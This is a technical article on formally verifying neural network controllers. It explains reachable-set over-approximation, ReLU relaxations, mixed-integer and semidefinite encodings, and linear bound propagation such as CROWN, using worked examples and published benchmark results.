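# Formal verification of neural network controllers: how the tightness of bounds depends on computation

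## Neural network controllers, reachable sets and what a tight bound is

A neural network controller is a neural network that takes the state of a physical system as input, such as the position and speed of a drone, and outputs the next control action, such as a thrust or a steering angle. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among the safety-critical fields that use such controllers. Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the system behaves as required from every starting state in a given set.

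Testing cannot supply such a proof. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues note in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) that industry relies widely on sampling, running a finite number of scenarios and looking for a failure, because it works on almost any system. But even ten million runs without a failure leave the states between the samples unchecked. A proof has to cover those states too, so verifiers use bounds, which are numbers or shapes that provably contain everything the system can do. Tight bounds prove more than loose ones, which often prove nothing, but they can require thousands of times as much computation.

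### The closed loop and the property to prove

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Its equations of motion give the next state, x' = f(x, u), from the current state x and the control action u. The controller is a function π that supplies the action, u = π(x). Substituting π(x) for u gives a single map, x' = f(x, π(x)), which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls the closed-loop map. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. At every time step, the controller sends an action to the plant and receives the resulting state.

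The reachable set at time t contains all the states the closed loop can be in after t steps, from a given set of starting states. It is defined recursively, by applying the closed-loop map to every state in the set for time t to get the set for time t + 1. The same recursion works with wind or sensor noise, except that each state then has a set of possible successors instead of one.

The usual requirement is a reach-avoid property, meaning that within T time steps the system must reach a goal set G and must never enter an unsafe set A. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, point out that such properties can be combined to express many other requirements, including stability and the coordination of several vehicles. Published definitions differ slightly on when the system must reach G. Akinwande and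 colleagues let each starting state arrive at its own time, whereas Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, requires the whole reachable set to be inside G at the last step. Both forbid the reachable set from overlapping A at any step.

Exact reachable sets generally take too much computation to find. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set (often a box) that provably contains the true one. If the larger set lies inside G, so does the true set, and if the larger set does not overlap A, neither does the true set. The true set can meet either condition even when the larger set does not. If the larger set overlaps A, the system may still never enter any state in the overlap, so the verifier must return "unknown". It returns the same result for an unsafe controller as for a safe controller with a loose bound. Proving that a system is unsafe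 requires a specific starting state whose trajectory enters A.

A method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Any method that uses genuine over-approximations is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a violation. A single round of bounding is usually not complete. Li and colleagues describe the common way to achieve completeness. The verifier first searches for a violation by gradient descent. If it finds none, it bounds the whole starting set in one pass. If that is inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which cuts the set into pieces, bounds each piece, discards those that pass and cuts the rest again. Real runs have a time limit, so even a complete verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time.

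### Measuring tightness

Tightness is how close a computed bound is to the true extreme value, or a computed set to the true set. For a single quantity, the natural measure is the width of its interval. Jafarpour and colleagues define the smallest valid interval as running from the function's lowest value over the input box to its highest, and any extra width is looseness.

For sets of states, volume measures tightness. Everett divides the area of the computed set by the area of the smallest box around a sample of simulated states, then subtracts one, so that zero means a perfect fit. Samples can miss the extreme states, so this measure may make a method look somewhat looser than it is.

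Many bounds come from solving an optimization problem, such as finding the largest value the next state can take. A relaxation is an easier problem whose feasible solutions include all those of the original, so its optimum is a valid bound. In *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021) measure the error by the relaxation gap, which is the relaxed optimum minus the true one.

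The acceptable error depends on the margin between the true reachable set and the unsafe set. A crude bound is enough to verify a drone that stays ten metres from the wall, and tightening the bound further has no benefit.

### The triangle relaxation of one neuron

Inside the network, the error in linear bounds comes from the activation functions, because the weighted sums between them add none. The most common activation in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero. When a neuron's input z lies between l and u, the neuron passes its input on unchanged if l ≥ 0 and outputs zero if u ≤ 0. In both cases it is linear over this range and needs no relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the input may fall on either side of the kink, and the neuron is called unstable.

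Over [l, u] the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region around this bent line is the triangle with those three corners. Three inequalities on the output y describe it:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) credit the formula to Ehlers (2017) and observe that no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter.

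The two lower edges follow the ReLU exactly, so all the error lies between the ReLU and the slanted top edge. Left of zero the ReLU equals 0 and the vertical distance is u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises. Right of zero the ReLU equals z, and the distance is u(z − l)/(u − l) − z = −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z rises. The largest gap therefore sits at the kink, where z = 0, and equals

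−lu/(u − l).

If w = u − l is the width of the interval and p = u/w is the share of it above zero, the gap is p(1 − p)w. This is at most w/4, which it reaches only when the interval is symmetric about zero. Narrowing the interval therefore lowers the maximum gap, but the actual gap also depends on where the kink falls within the interval. The interval [−1, 1] has a gap of 0.5, while [−0.01, 1], about half as wide, has a gap of roughly 0.01.

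Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that keeping both lower edges of every triangle can make the number of constraints on a neuron grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Linear bound propagation, the method of the CROWN family of verifiers, keeps the top edge and a single lower line, y ≥ αz, which is sound for any slope α from 0 to 1. Interval bound propagation is cruder still. It passes only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from layer to layer, and for an unstable ReLU those bounds are 0 and u.

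The triangle relaxation is optimal for a single ReLU, but that does not guarantee exact bounds for a whole network. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network can compute even max(x, y) in such a way that the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds on every input box. Some tighter relaxations enclose several neurons of a layer jointly. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) instead relaxes a single neuron as a function of its individual inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation considers only their weighted sum. This method verified significantly more instances than comparable algorithms did, for a modest increase in computation.

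### One step, worked in full

Take a plant with a single state variable, x' = x + u, and a controller with two neurons,

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x),

and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. For positive x only the neuron ReLU(x) is active and u = −0.5x. For negative x only ReLU(−x) is active, and u = −0.5x again. The controller is a straight line in disguise, the closed loop is x' = 0.5x, and the true next set is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that works through the network neuron by neuron has to get there without this shortcut.

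Interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU's output by [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. This bound on the controller is exact, because u reaches both extremes. Adding the interval for x, [−1, 1], gives [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times the true width and wider than the starting set. The bound therefore doesn't rule out divergence, even though the system halves its state at every step.

All of that loss comes from adding the ranges of x and u as if the two were independent. The upper end, 1.5, needs x = 1 and u = 0.5 together, but the controller outputs 0.5 only at x = −1. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem: when a variable appears several times in a calculation, the method treats each appearance as a separate variable. Jafarpour and colleagues note that bounding the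 controller separately in a closed loop amounts to treating it as an adversary that can choose the worst action in its range at every state.

Bounding the controller and the plant separately can make the bounds far looser. Everett compares several methods on a double integrator, a textbook plant with a position and a velocity, under a controller with two layers of five neurons. One method that bounded the controller and plant separately took 0.023 seconds and had an error of 654,556 on the area measure. A method that bounded them together, with linear bounds on the controller, took 0.017 seconds and had an error of 1,590. Keeping track of which action belongs to which state cut the error by a factor of about 400 without taking more computing time.

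**Linear bounds.** Both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so the top edge of each triangle is (z + 1)/2 and the lower line is αz. To bound x' from above, use the lower line for ReLU(x), because its coefficient in the controller is negative, and the top edge for ReLU(−x):

x' ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.5(1 − x)/2 = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − 0.5α). A slope of 0 gives [−1, 1], and a slope of 1 gives [−0.5, 0.5], which is the exact set. The full triangle, with both lower edges, also gives the exact set and requires no choice of slope.

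Looking at either neuron alone gives no reason to prefer slope 1. Over [−1, 1], the area between the top edge and the lower line is exactly 1 for every α. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes standard CROWN implementations as setting the slope by a fixed rule from the neuron's input bounds. Here those bounds don't determine which slope is better, although the choice changes the answer by a factor of two. The better slope depends on the whole expression, including the plant, so finding it requires optimizing over α.

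The other remedy is to split the input interval into smaller cells and apply the same crude method to each. We divide [−1, 1] into N equal cells, with N even so that no cell straddles zero. In a cell [a, b] with a ≥ 0, the action lies in [−0.5b, −0.5a], so interval arithmetic bounds x' within [a − 0.5b, b − 0.5a]. The largest upper bound is 0.5 + 1/N, from the last cell, where a = 1 − 2/N and b = 1. By symmetry, the cells together give [−0.5 − 1/N, 0.5 + 1/N], which has width 1 + 2/N.

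| Method | Computed next set | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no cuts | [−1.5, 1.5] | 3 |
| Intervals, 2 cells | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Intervals, 10 cells | [−0.6, 0.6] | 1.2 |
| Intervals, 100 cells | [−0.51, 0.51] | 1.02 |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [−1, 1] | 2 |
| Linear bounds, slope 1 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 (exact) |
| Linear bounds, any slope, 2 cells | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 (exact) |

The two-cell rows separate relaxation error from dependency error. A cut at zero makes both neurons stable in each cell, which removes the relaxation error and makes linear bounds exact. Anderson and colleagues prove that for any network with one hidden layer, cutting the input set along the kinks of all the neurons removes the relaxation gap, although this can produce up to 2^n pieces for n neurons. Interval bounds still have a width of 2 after the same cut, because they treat x and u as separate variables within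 each cell. This dependency error shrinks only as the cells get narrower.

If the unsafe set contains every state from 1.2 upwards, uncut intervals give the result "unknown", while linear bounds with either slope prove safety. If the unsafe set begins at 0.6, slope 0 also fails, slope 1 still proves safety, and intervals need 12 cells to do so. At 0.51 they need 102, since the number of cells grows as one over the margin. If the unsafe set begins at 0.4, no bound can prove safety, because x = 1 leads to 0.5, which is unsafe.

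Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, work through a similar case, a toy network that turns the distance and angle of an approaching aircraft into a steering angle that must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gave an output range of [0, 22], which is too loose to prove that the limit holds. Bisecting the input ranges gave [2, 20], which is just tight enough. Carrying linear expressions through the network gave [6, 16] without any bisection.

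### What computation can buy

There are three ways to use extra computing time in the example. The first is to use a better relaxation, which can replace intervals with lines, replace single lower lines with whole triangles, or enclose several neurons together. The second is to find better parameters within the same relaxation, here the slope α. The third is to use more cells. With one state variable, a hundred cells take almost no time to compute, but halving the range of each of n variables already produces 2ⁿ cells.

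The tightness of bounds depends on how the function is written as well as on the verifier. Harapanahalli and colleagues give an example in which an expression must not exceed zero. Interval arithmetic gives [−5.75, 1.5] for the expression in its usual form, but it gives [−5, 0] for an algebraically equal form, which proves that the requirement holds. Rewriting a network can also tighten its bounds. In the worked example, replacing the two neurons with the single linear unit −0.5x makes linear bounds exact, with no slope to tune and nothing to cut.

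Researchers disagree about where to put the computational effort. Some favour exact or near-exact optimization. A mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can represent each neuron as on or off and return 0.5 as the true maximum of x'. They argue that the extra computation is justified because slack in the bounds at one time step carries into the next. Others argue that linear bounds, which are quick to compute, achieve more in the same time when repeated over huge numbers of cells on parallel hardware. A third group would put the effort in before verification, by building or training controllers for which these quick bounds are already tight.

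For a plant with one state and a controller with two neurons, all three approaches arrive at [−0.5, 0.5] immediately. They differ on larger problems. One question is whether an extra minute of computing achieves more when used for a tighter relaxation or for more cells. Another is how fast verification time grows with the size of the network, given that the exact problem is NP-complete and no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. It also matters how quickly errors build up over time steps and state variables, how much of the work extra processor cores and GPUs can share, and which safety-critical systems any of these methods can verify today.

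## The case for exact and near-exact optimization

Bounds that take little computation lose some tightness at every unstable neuron, and these losses compound over several time steps. One alternative is to put the whole closed loop into a single optimization problem and use more computation to find the true extreme values, or values very close to them. Mixed-integer programs give exact answers, while semidefinite programs, which describe neurons by quadratic constraints, give near-exact ones. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) lists these two as the common frameworks for proving that neural network controllers are stable.

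*Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) provides the best evidence that computing exact bounds can save more time than it takes. For one type of controller, computing exact bounds on every neuron took about nineteen minutes but cut each later optimization from about seventeen minutes to six seconds.

### The big-M encoding

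Take a ReLU with input z, output y and known bounds L ≤ z ≤ U, where L < 0 < U. Add a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Four inequalities then reproduce the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ z − L(1 − s),  y ≤ Us.

If s = 1, the second and third inequalities force y = z. If s = 0, the first and last force y = 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. L and U are called big-M constants because they must be large enough that an inequality has no effect when it should not apply. Any valid bounds work as long as s is a whole number.

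A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, too many to try one by one. The solver starts by letting every s take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program it can solve quickly. If the answer is inconclusive, the solver uses branch and bound, fixing one neuron's s at 0 in one case and at 1 in the other. It discards any case whose relaxed bound is no better than a solution it already has. A tight relaxation lets it discard cases before splitting them further.

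The constants set the strength of this relaxation. Eliminating s from the last two inequalities gives

y ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

which is the top edge of the triangle relaxation, with L and U in place of the neuron's true bounds. Constants that are ten times too wide therefore leave a gap at the kink ten times too large.

Loose bounds on neuron inputs slow a mixed-integer solver but don't change its answer. In the plant x' = x + u with u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x), both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so the best bounds are −1 and 1. With bounds −M and M, the relaxed maximum of x' is 0.5 + (M − 1)/4, which is exact at M = 1 but rises to 2.75 at M = 10. The mixed-integer maximum is 0.5 in both cases. With M = 10, the solver has to branch on ReLU(−x) to find it. x' is at most 0.5 with that neuron off and at most 0 with it on. One extra branch takes little time, but a controller with a hundred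 unstable neurons can need an enormous number of them.

Good constants can also remove branches altogether, because a neuron that they prove stable needs no on/off variable.

### Grouping a neuron's inputs

The big-M relaxation is somewhat loose even with perfect constants, because it depends only on the weighted sum z. Consider y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Here z lies in [−1, 1], so the relaxation allows y to be as large as (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5. The convex hull, the smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph, requires both y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂, so it allows only 0 there.

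Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, developed an encoding that covers the range between the two. It divides the neuron's inputs into P groups. Let zₚ be the weighted sum of group p, with bounds Lₚ and Uₚ, and let b be the neuron's constant term. Each group gets an auxiliary variable vₚ, which equals zₚ when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

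y = Σvₚ + sb,  y ≥ 0,  Σ(zₚ − vₚ) + (1 − s)b ≤ 0,

sLₚ ≤ vₚ ≤ sUₚ,  (1 − s)Lₚ ≤ zₚ − vₚ ≤ (1 − s)Uₚ.

The last line gives two upper limits on each vₚ, sUₚ and zₚ − (1 − s)Lₚ. Choosing one limit for each group and adding them up gives an upper bound on y, so P groups produce 2ᴾ bounds. With P = 1, these are the two upper bounds of the big-M encoding. With one group per input, they describe the convex hull. In the example above, P = 2 supplies the missing constraints y ≤ x₁ and y ≤ x₂. Tsay and colleagues prove the big-M and convex hull results, and also that merging two groups always loosens the relaxation.

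The tightest encoding is often not the fastest, because every group adds a variable to every neuron and slows down each linear program in the search. On 100 problems with a handwriting classifier of two 100-neuron layers, the solver finished 38 within an hour using big-M, 59 using two groups and 48 using four. For a network of the same shape trained on colour photographs, the counts were 62, 69 and 85, and performance dropped at around seven groups. It also works better to group inputs with similar weights, because if inputs with weights of 1 and 100 share a group, the group's bounds barely constrain the input with the smaller weight.

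### Tightening the constants

Interval arithmetic supplies big-M constants almost for free, but they get looser with every layer. Optimization-based bound tightening computes better ones by solving two optimization problems per neuron, one for the smallest possible z and one for the largest, subject to the constraints of all earlier layers. It works from the input forwards, so each neuron benefits from the bounds before it. There are three main versions:

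- **Mixed-integer tightening** keeps every s a whole number and finds the exact range of each neuron. For neurons near the end of the network, each of these problems can be almost as hard as the original verification problem.
- **Linear tightening** lets s vary between 0 and 1. It is much faster but gives looser bounds, and how loose they are depends on the encoding. With the big-M encoding it gives the same bounds as linear bound propagation with fully optimized slopes.
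- **Layer-wise tightening** takes the previous layer's bounds as given and optimizes over a single layer. For a fixed width, its cost grows linearly with depth, whereas Sosnin and Tsay put the growth for full tightening as exponential. It loses any dependency that spans more than one layer.

*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) rejects the mixed-integer version of bound tightening because the effort quickly outweighs the time it saves afterwards. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) raises a similar concern about the linear version, since solving two linear programs per neuron takes a lot of computation in large, deep networks. Tightening is more worthwhile when several later optimizations can share the same bounds, as is often the case for controllers, because enclosing a reachable set takes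 one optimization per facet.

### A controller over four time steps

Sosnin and Tsay tested networks that imitate model predictive control, which picks each action by solving an optimization problem over a forecast of the plant's behavior. Solving that problem at every step can be too slow for a small onboard computer. A trained network is much faster, but the original method's guarantees do not automatically apply to it.

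Their plant is linear, with four state variables and two control inputs. They trained 100 deep networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 wide ones with a single layer of 60, each on 30,000 examples. For every network they chose a random direction and computed how far the state could move in that direction after four time steps, which gives one facet of a polytope around the reachable set. The solver had an hour and up to 32 processor threads.

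Because the plant is linear, its equations act as one more layer of weights. Four steps of a six-layer controller therefore form a single network with 24 hidden layers and 240 neurons. The results for the deep networks follow, with the relaxation gap as a percentage and times in seconds.

| Source of the bounds | Average relaxation gap | Bounding time | Solving time | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
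| Intervals | 2,217,424% | 0.03 | 996 | 76 |
| Linear bounds, slopes set by a rule | 463,992% | 1.35 | 933 | 73 |
| Linear bounds, slopes optimized | 8,302% | 65 | 572 | 82 |
| Layer-wise tightening | 66,960% | 1.65 | 809 | 76 |
| Linear tightening, big-M | 5,016% | 9.4 | 423 | 86 |
| Linear tightening, P = 2 | 4,168% | 38 | 345 | 86 |
| Linear tightening, P = 4 | 3,134% | 85 | 272 | 96 |
| Mixed-integer tightening | 40% | 1,126 | 5.7 | 100 |

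The gaps are so large because errors multiply through the 24 layers. A good controller steers the state towards its target, so the true bounds shrink at each step. In a three-step example, only mixed-integer tightening produced bounds that shrank. The bounds from all the other methods grew exponentially, and interval bounds grew far faster than the rest.

Optimized slopes took longer and gave looser bounds than linear tightening with big-M, even though the two methods give the same bounds in the limit. Sosnin and Tsay stopped the slope optimization after 20 iterations, and it had not converged on a network this deep.

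Whether the exact bounds save time overall depends on how many facets the verifier needs. For n facets, mixed-integer tightening takes about 1,126 + 5.7n seconds in total, and linear tightening with P = 4 takes about 85 + 272n. The two totals are equal at n ≈ 3.9, so mixed-integer tightening is faster for four or more facets. It is faster than plain intervals for two or more. Checking only whether the system can cross one wall requires a single facet, for which P = 4 takes about six minutes and mixed-integer tightening about nineteen. But a bounded polytope in four dimensions has at least five facets, and a box has eight. Mixed-integer tightening also gives the exact box around the final states, which may already be enough to prove safety.

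The break-even point probably comes even sooner, because the average solving times cover only the networks that every method solved, at most 73 of the 100. The excluded networks are presumably harder, and the methods that use quicker bounds timed out on some of them. Only mixed-integer tightening led to an answer for all 100.

The case for exact bounds is weaker for the wide networks. Four steps give them only four hidden layers, so loose bounds have less opportunity to compound. Even with interval bounds, the solver finished all 100, in 63 seconds on average. Mixed-integer tightening took 431 seconds and reduced the solving time to 8 seconds, while P = 4 took 36 seconds and reduced it to 30. On those figures, exact bounds take less total time than P = 4 only from the nineteenth facet onward.

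Tight bounds on the network also help less when most of the difficulty comes from another part of the problem. In a second task, Sosnin and Tsay looked for the largest difference between the network's action and the one model predictive control would choose. The mixed-integer program must contain both controllers, and it represents the predictive controller through its optimality conditions, which also require on/off choices. For the deep networks, exact tightening narrowed the average range of the network's output from 130 to 23, but solving time fell only from 1,238 to 885 seconds, and the number of problems solved rose from 67 to 73. For the wide networks, the number solved rose from 19 to 25. Sosnin and Tsay attribute the limited improvement to the encoding of the predictive controller, which tighter bounds on the network don't change. They still recommend the tightest bounds for this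 task, because tightening takes only about five seconds with a single time step.

### Semidefinite relaxations and Reach-SDP

The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0 also describe a ReLU exactly, without an on/off variable. The last constraint forces y = 0 or y = z. Constraints with products are hard to handle directly, but they allow a different kind of proof, in which the safety margin is written as a sum of nonnegative terms.

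In the one-variable plant, let y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x), so that x' = x − 0.5y₁ + 0.5y₂. To prove that x' never exceeds 0.5 when x is in [−1, 1], write

0.5 − x' = ½(y₁ − x) + ¼(1 − x²) + ¼(1 − x − y₂)² + ¼y₂² − ½y₂(y₂ + x).

The first term is non-negative because y₁ ≥ x, and the second because x lies between −1 and 1. The next two are squares, and the last is zero because y₂ is a ReLU of −x. So 0.5 − x' ≥ 0, which is the exact bound, and the proof involves no branching or splitting.

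The coefficients ½ and ¼ are multipliers, and a semidefinite program finds them automatically. A semidefinite program is an optimization problem in which an unknown matrix M must be positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, vᵀMv can be written as a sum of squares.

Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, applied the idea to closed loops with linear plants. They collect the state, the outputs of all neurons, the control action and the number 1 into a single vector v, and build three matrices. M_in describes the starting set and M_mid describes the network, and both satisfy vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every v that the real system can produce. M_out describes a candidate facet of the next reachable set, which holds wherever vᵀM_out v ≤ 0. If the sum

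M_in + M_mid + M_out

is negative semidefinite, meaning that vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every v, the facet is valid for every starting state, since the first two terms can only be positive or zero. The solver adjusts the multipliers inside the matrices to push the facet inwards as far as it will go. A polytope needs one semidefinite program per facet, while an ellipsoid needs only one in total. The resulting set becomes the starting set for the next step.

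The gain in tightness comes from constraints that involve several neurons at once. For any two ReLUs, for example,

(y₂ − y₁)² ≤ (y₂ − y₁)(z₂ − z₁),

which means that two outputs can't differ by more than their inputs do. Triangles drawn around each neuron separately don't contain this information. Hu and colleagues used the method to verify a double integrator over six steps and a quadrotor with 64 neurons over ten, in both cases with a network trained to copy model predictive control.

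The difficulty is the size of the matrix. It has one row for each state variable and each neuron, two for each control input and one for the constant, which makes 20 rows for the double integrator and 77 for the quadrotor. The number of pair constraints grows with the square of the number of neurons, and 64 neurons have 2,016 pairs. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, whose computation per iteration grows with the cube of the matrix size, so doubling the neurons requires roughly eight times as much computation per iteration. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaced the semidefinite program with a linear one for this reason.

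### Cheaper semidefinite and multi-neuron bounds

In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to keep most of the tightness of a semidefinite program without its large matrix. When the inputs lie in a ball, linear bound propagation bounds each neuron over the surrounding box, whose corners in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. SDP-CROWN uses a semidefinite relaxation to derive a formula for linear bounds that need to hold only inside the ball. The formula adds one parameter per layer, instead of the n² that a full semidefinite program needs for a layer of n neurons, and it can tighten a bound by a factor of up to √n.

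On an image classifier with 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN proved that 63.5% of test images were safe from small perturbations, taking 73 seconds per image. Linear bounds with optimized slopes proved only 2.5% safe, and adding branch and bound raised that to 5%. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5%. SDP-CROWN's bounds are still considerably looser than those of a full semidefinite relaxation. On the one network small enough for the full relaxation, it proved 53% of images safe in about 18 minutes each, while SDP-CROWN proved 32.5% safe in 2.5 seconds each.

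Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks to react weakly to changes in their inputs. Without such training, SDP-CROWN does much worse, because a weight matrix can stretch a ball into a long, tilted ellipsoid that an upright one encloses only loosely. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tilted shape. That would normally bring back the large matrix constraint, but the paper replaces it with a stricter condition on the sums of the matrix's rows, which a GPU can check quickly. On a photograph classifier without the special training, this raised the proportion of images proved safe from 9% to 39.5% and the time per image from 8 to 25 seconds. Adding branch and bound raised the proportion to 49%, out of a possible 63.5%. These gains may not carry over to controllers, because both methods were designed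 for ball-shaped input sets, whereas many closed-loop problems start from a box, which linear bound propagation already handles well.

Other work tightens the semidefinite relaxation further. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2025) gives conditions under which the relaxation has no gap for single-layer networks. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative. On random networks with ten hidden neurons, the resulting bound matched the exact mixed-integer answer in 95% of cases.

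To save time, Zhang and colleagues replace the n × n matrix with the product of an n × 2 matrix and its transpose, which leaves 2n unknowns instead of n². The smaller problem is no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local optimum, whose value is not a valid bound. A sound verifier therefore has to prove that the optimum is global. At present, that proof requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure still requires a lot of computation.

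A verifier can also apply joint constraints to only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select these neurons with the same kind of rule that verifiers use to choose where to branch. In their worked example, the task is to prove that a network's output never falls below zero. Bounding each neuron separately gives an output range of [−0.15, 40.1], whose lower bound is slightly too low to prove this. Joint constraints on two neurons tighten the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves the property. Treating all four unstable neurons jointly gives the same range but takes more computation.

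With a limit of almost four hours per problem, the verifier Marabou solved 202 of 344 robustness problems using separate bounds, 94 using joint bounds on nearly all neurons, and 301 using joint bounds on a selected few. Computing joint bounds on nearly all neurons often used up the time before the search had made progress. The exception was a network with multiplication and softmax functions, where this method solved all 36 problems and selective joint bounds solved 29. Separate bounds were fastest on many easy problems, which didn't need tighter bounds.

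### Smooth activations and large networks

One objection is that exact encodings apply only to piecewise-linear functions such as the ReLU. A mixed-integer linear program cannot exactly represent the smooth activations that many controllers use, such as the sigmoid or tanh, or the nonlinear dynamics of most plants.

Near-exact methods do extend to smooth activations. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, confine a sigmoid φ(z) between two lines with the single constraint

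(φ − 0.5)(0.25z + 0.5 − φ) ≥ 0,

and tighten it by using two such regions instead of one. They also reduce the cost. Each layer of a network interacts directly only with its neighbours, so they can break the large matrix constraint into several smaller ones. To keep that structure they give up the constraints on arbitrary pairs of neurons. Shmuel and Katz's joint constraints work for smooth activations too, and on a network that included sigmoids they raised the number of solved problems from 18 to 27 out of 36.

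To handle nonlinear plants, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) bounds each nonlinear function in the plant from above and below by surfaces made of flat pieces, and puts these bounds into the same mixed-integer program as the controller. The solver then finds the exact extremes of this slightly enlarged problem. The only error in that step comes from the bounds on the plant, and using more pieces can reduce it. But each step ends with a box around the reachable set, so repeating the procedure can still produce a coarse result.

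The objection about size is harder to answer in general. Hu and colleagues say that mixed-integer reachability scales poorly with network size and with the volume and dimension of the starting set. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit for full semidefinite relaxations at about 10,000 neurons. But controllers can be far smaller than image classifiers. A ReLU network can represent model predictive control of a linear plant exactly, and Sosnin and Tsay note that fewer than 100 neurons are typically enough for an accurate copy when the plant has few state variables.

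The number of time steps may limit exact verification more than the size of the controller does. Each step adds another copy of the network to the optimization problem, and 60 neurons over four steps took nineteen minutes to bound exactly. For a long horizon, the verifier has to stop every few steps, enclose the reachable set in a simpler shape and start again from there. Each restart adds an error that exact optimization between restarts cannot remove.

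## The case for cheap linear bounds and many splits

A verifier can also compute a very large number of loose bounds. The main argument for this is speed. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared a new verifier with an older one on 100 image-classification problems, using the same rule for choosing splits. The older verifier solved a linear program for every case. It averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per problem, and ran out of time on 36% of them. The newer one used linear bound propagation on a GPU. It averaged about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds, and ran out of time on 6%. It therefore worked through cases about 5,000 times as fast. The one-hour limit cut many of the older verifier's runs short, so it would have needed more than 1,000 cases on average to finish every problem.

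### CROWN: one linear bound for the whole network

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds a network's output by a linear function of its input.

To bound an output f from below, CROWN starts at the last hidden layer, where f is a weighted sum of neuron outputs y. It replaces each y with a line in that neuron's input z. If y has a positive weight, CROWN uses the lower line αz. If the weight is negative, it uses the top edge of the triangle, because a negative weight turns an upper bound on y into a lower bound on f. The result is linear in the inputs z, and each z is itself a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. CROWN substitutes those sums and repeats the procedure until it reaches the network's input:

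f(x) ≥ a·x + c  for every x in the starting set.

Over a box with centre x₀ and half-widths εᵢ, the lowest value of the right-hand side is

a·x₀ − Σ εᵢ|aᵢ| + c,

because the minimum puts each coordinate at whichever end of its range lowers the sum. This takes one line of arithmetic and no solver. The same procedure works for smooth activations such as tanh, for which CROWN uses tangents and chords as the upper and lower lines.

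Most of the computation goes into finding the range [l, u] of each neuron, which the lines depend on. CROWN treats every neuron as if it were an output and runs the same backward pass from it. For a layer of n neurons, this takes one product of n × n matrices for each earlier layer. A network with m layers needs about m²/2 such products, and each takes about n³ multiplications, so the total grows as m²n³. Doubling the depth multiplies the work by four, and doubling the width by eight. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. They noted that Reluplex, an exact solver of the time, could take several hours on 300 neurons.

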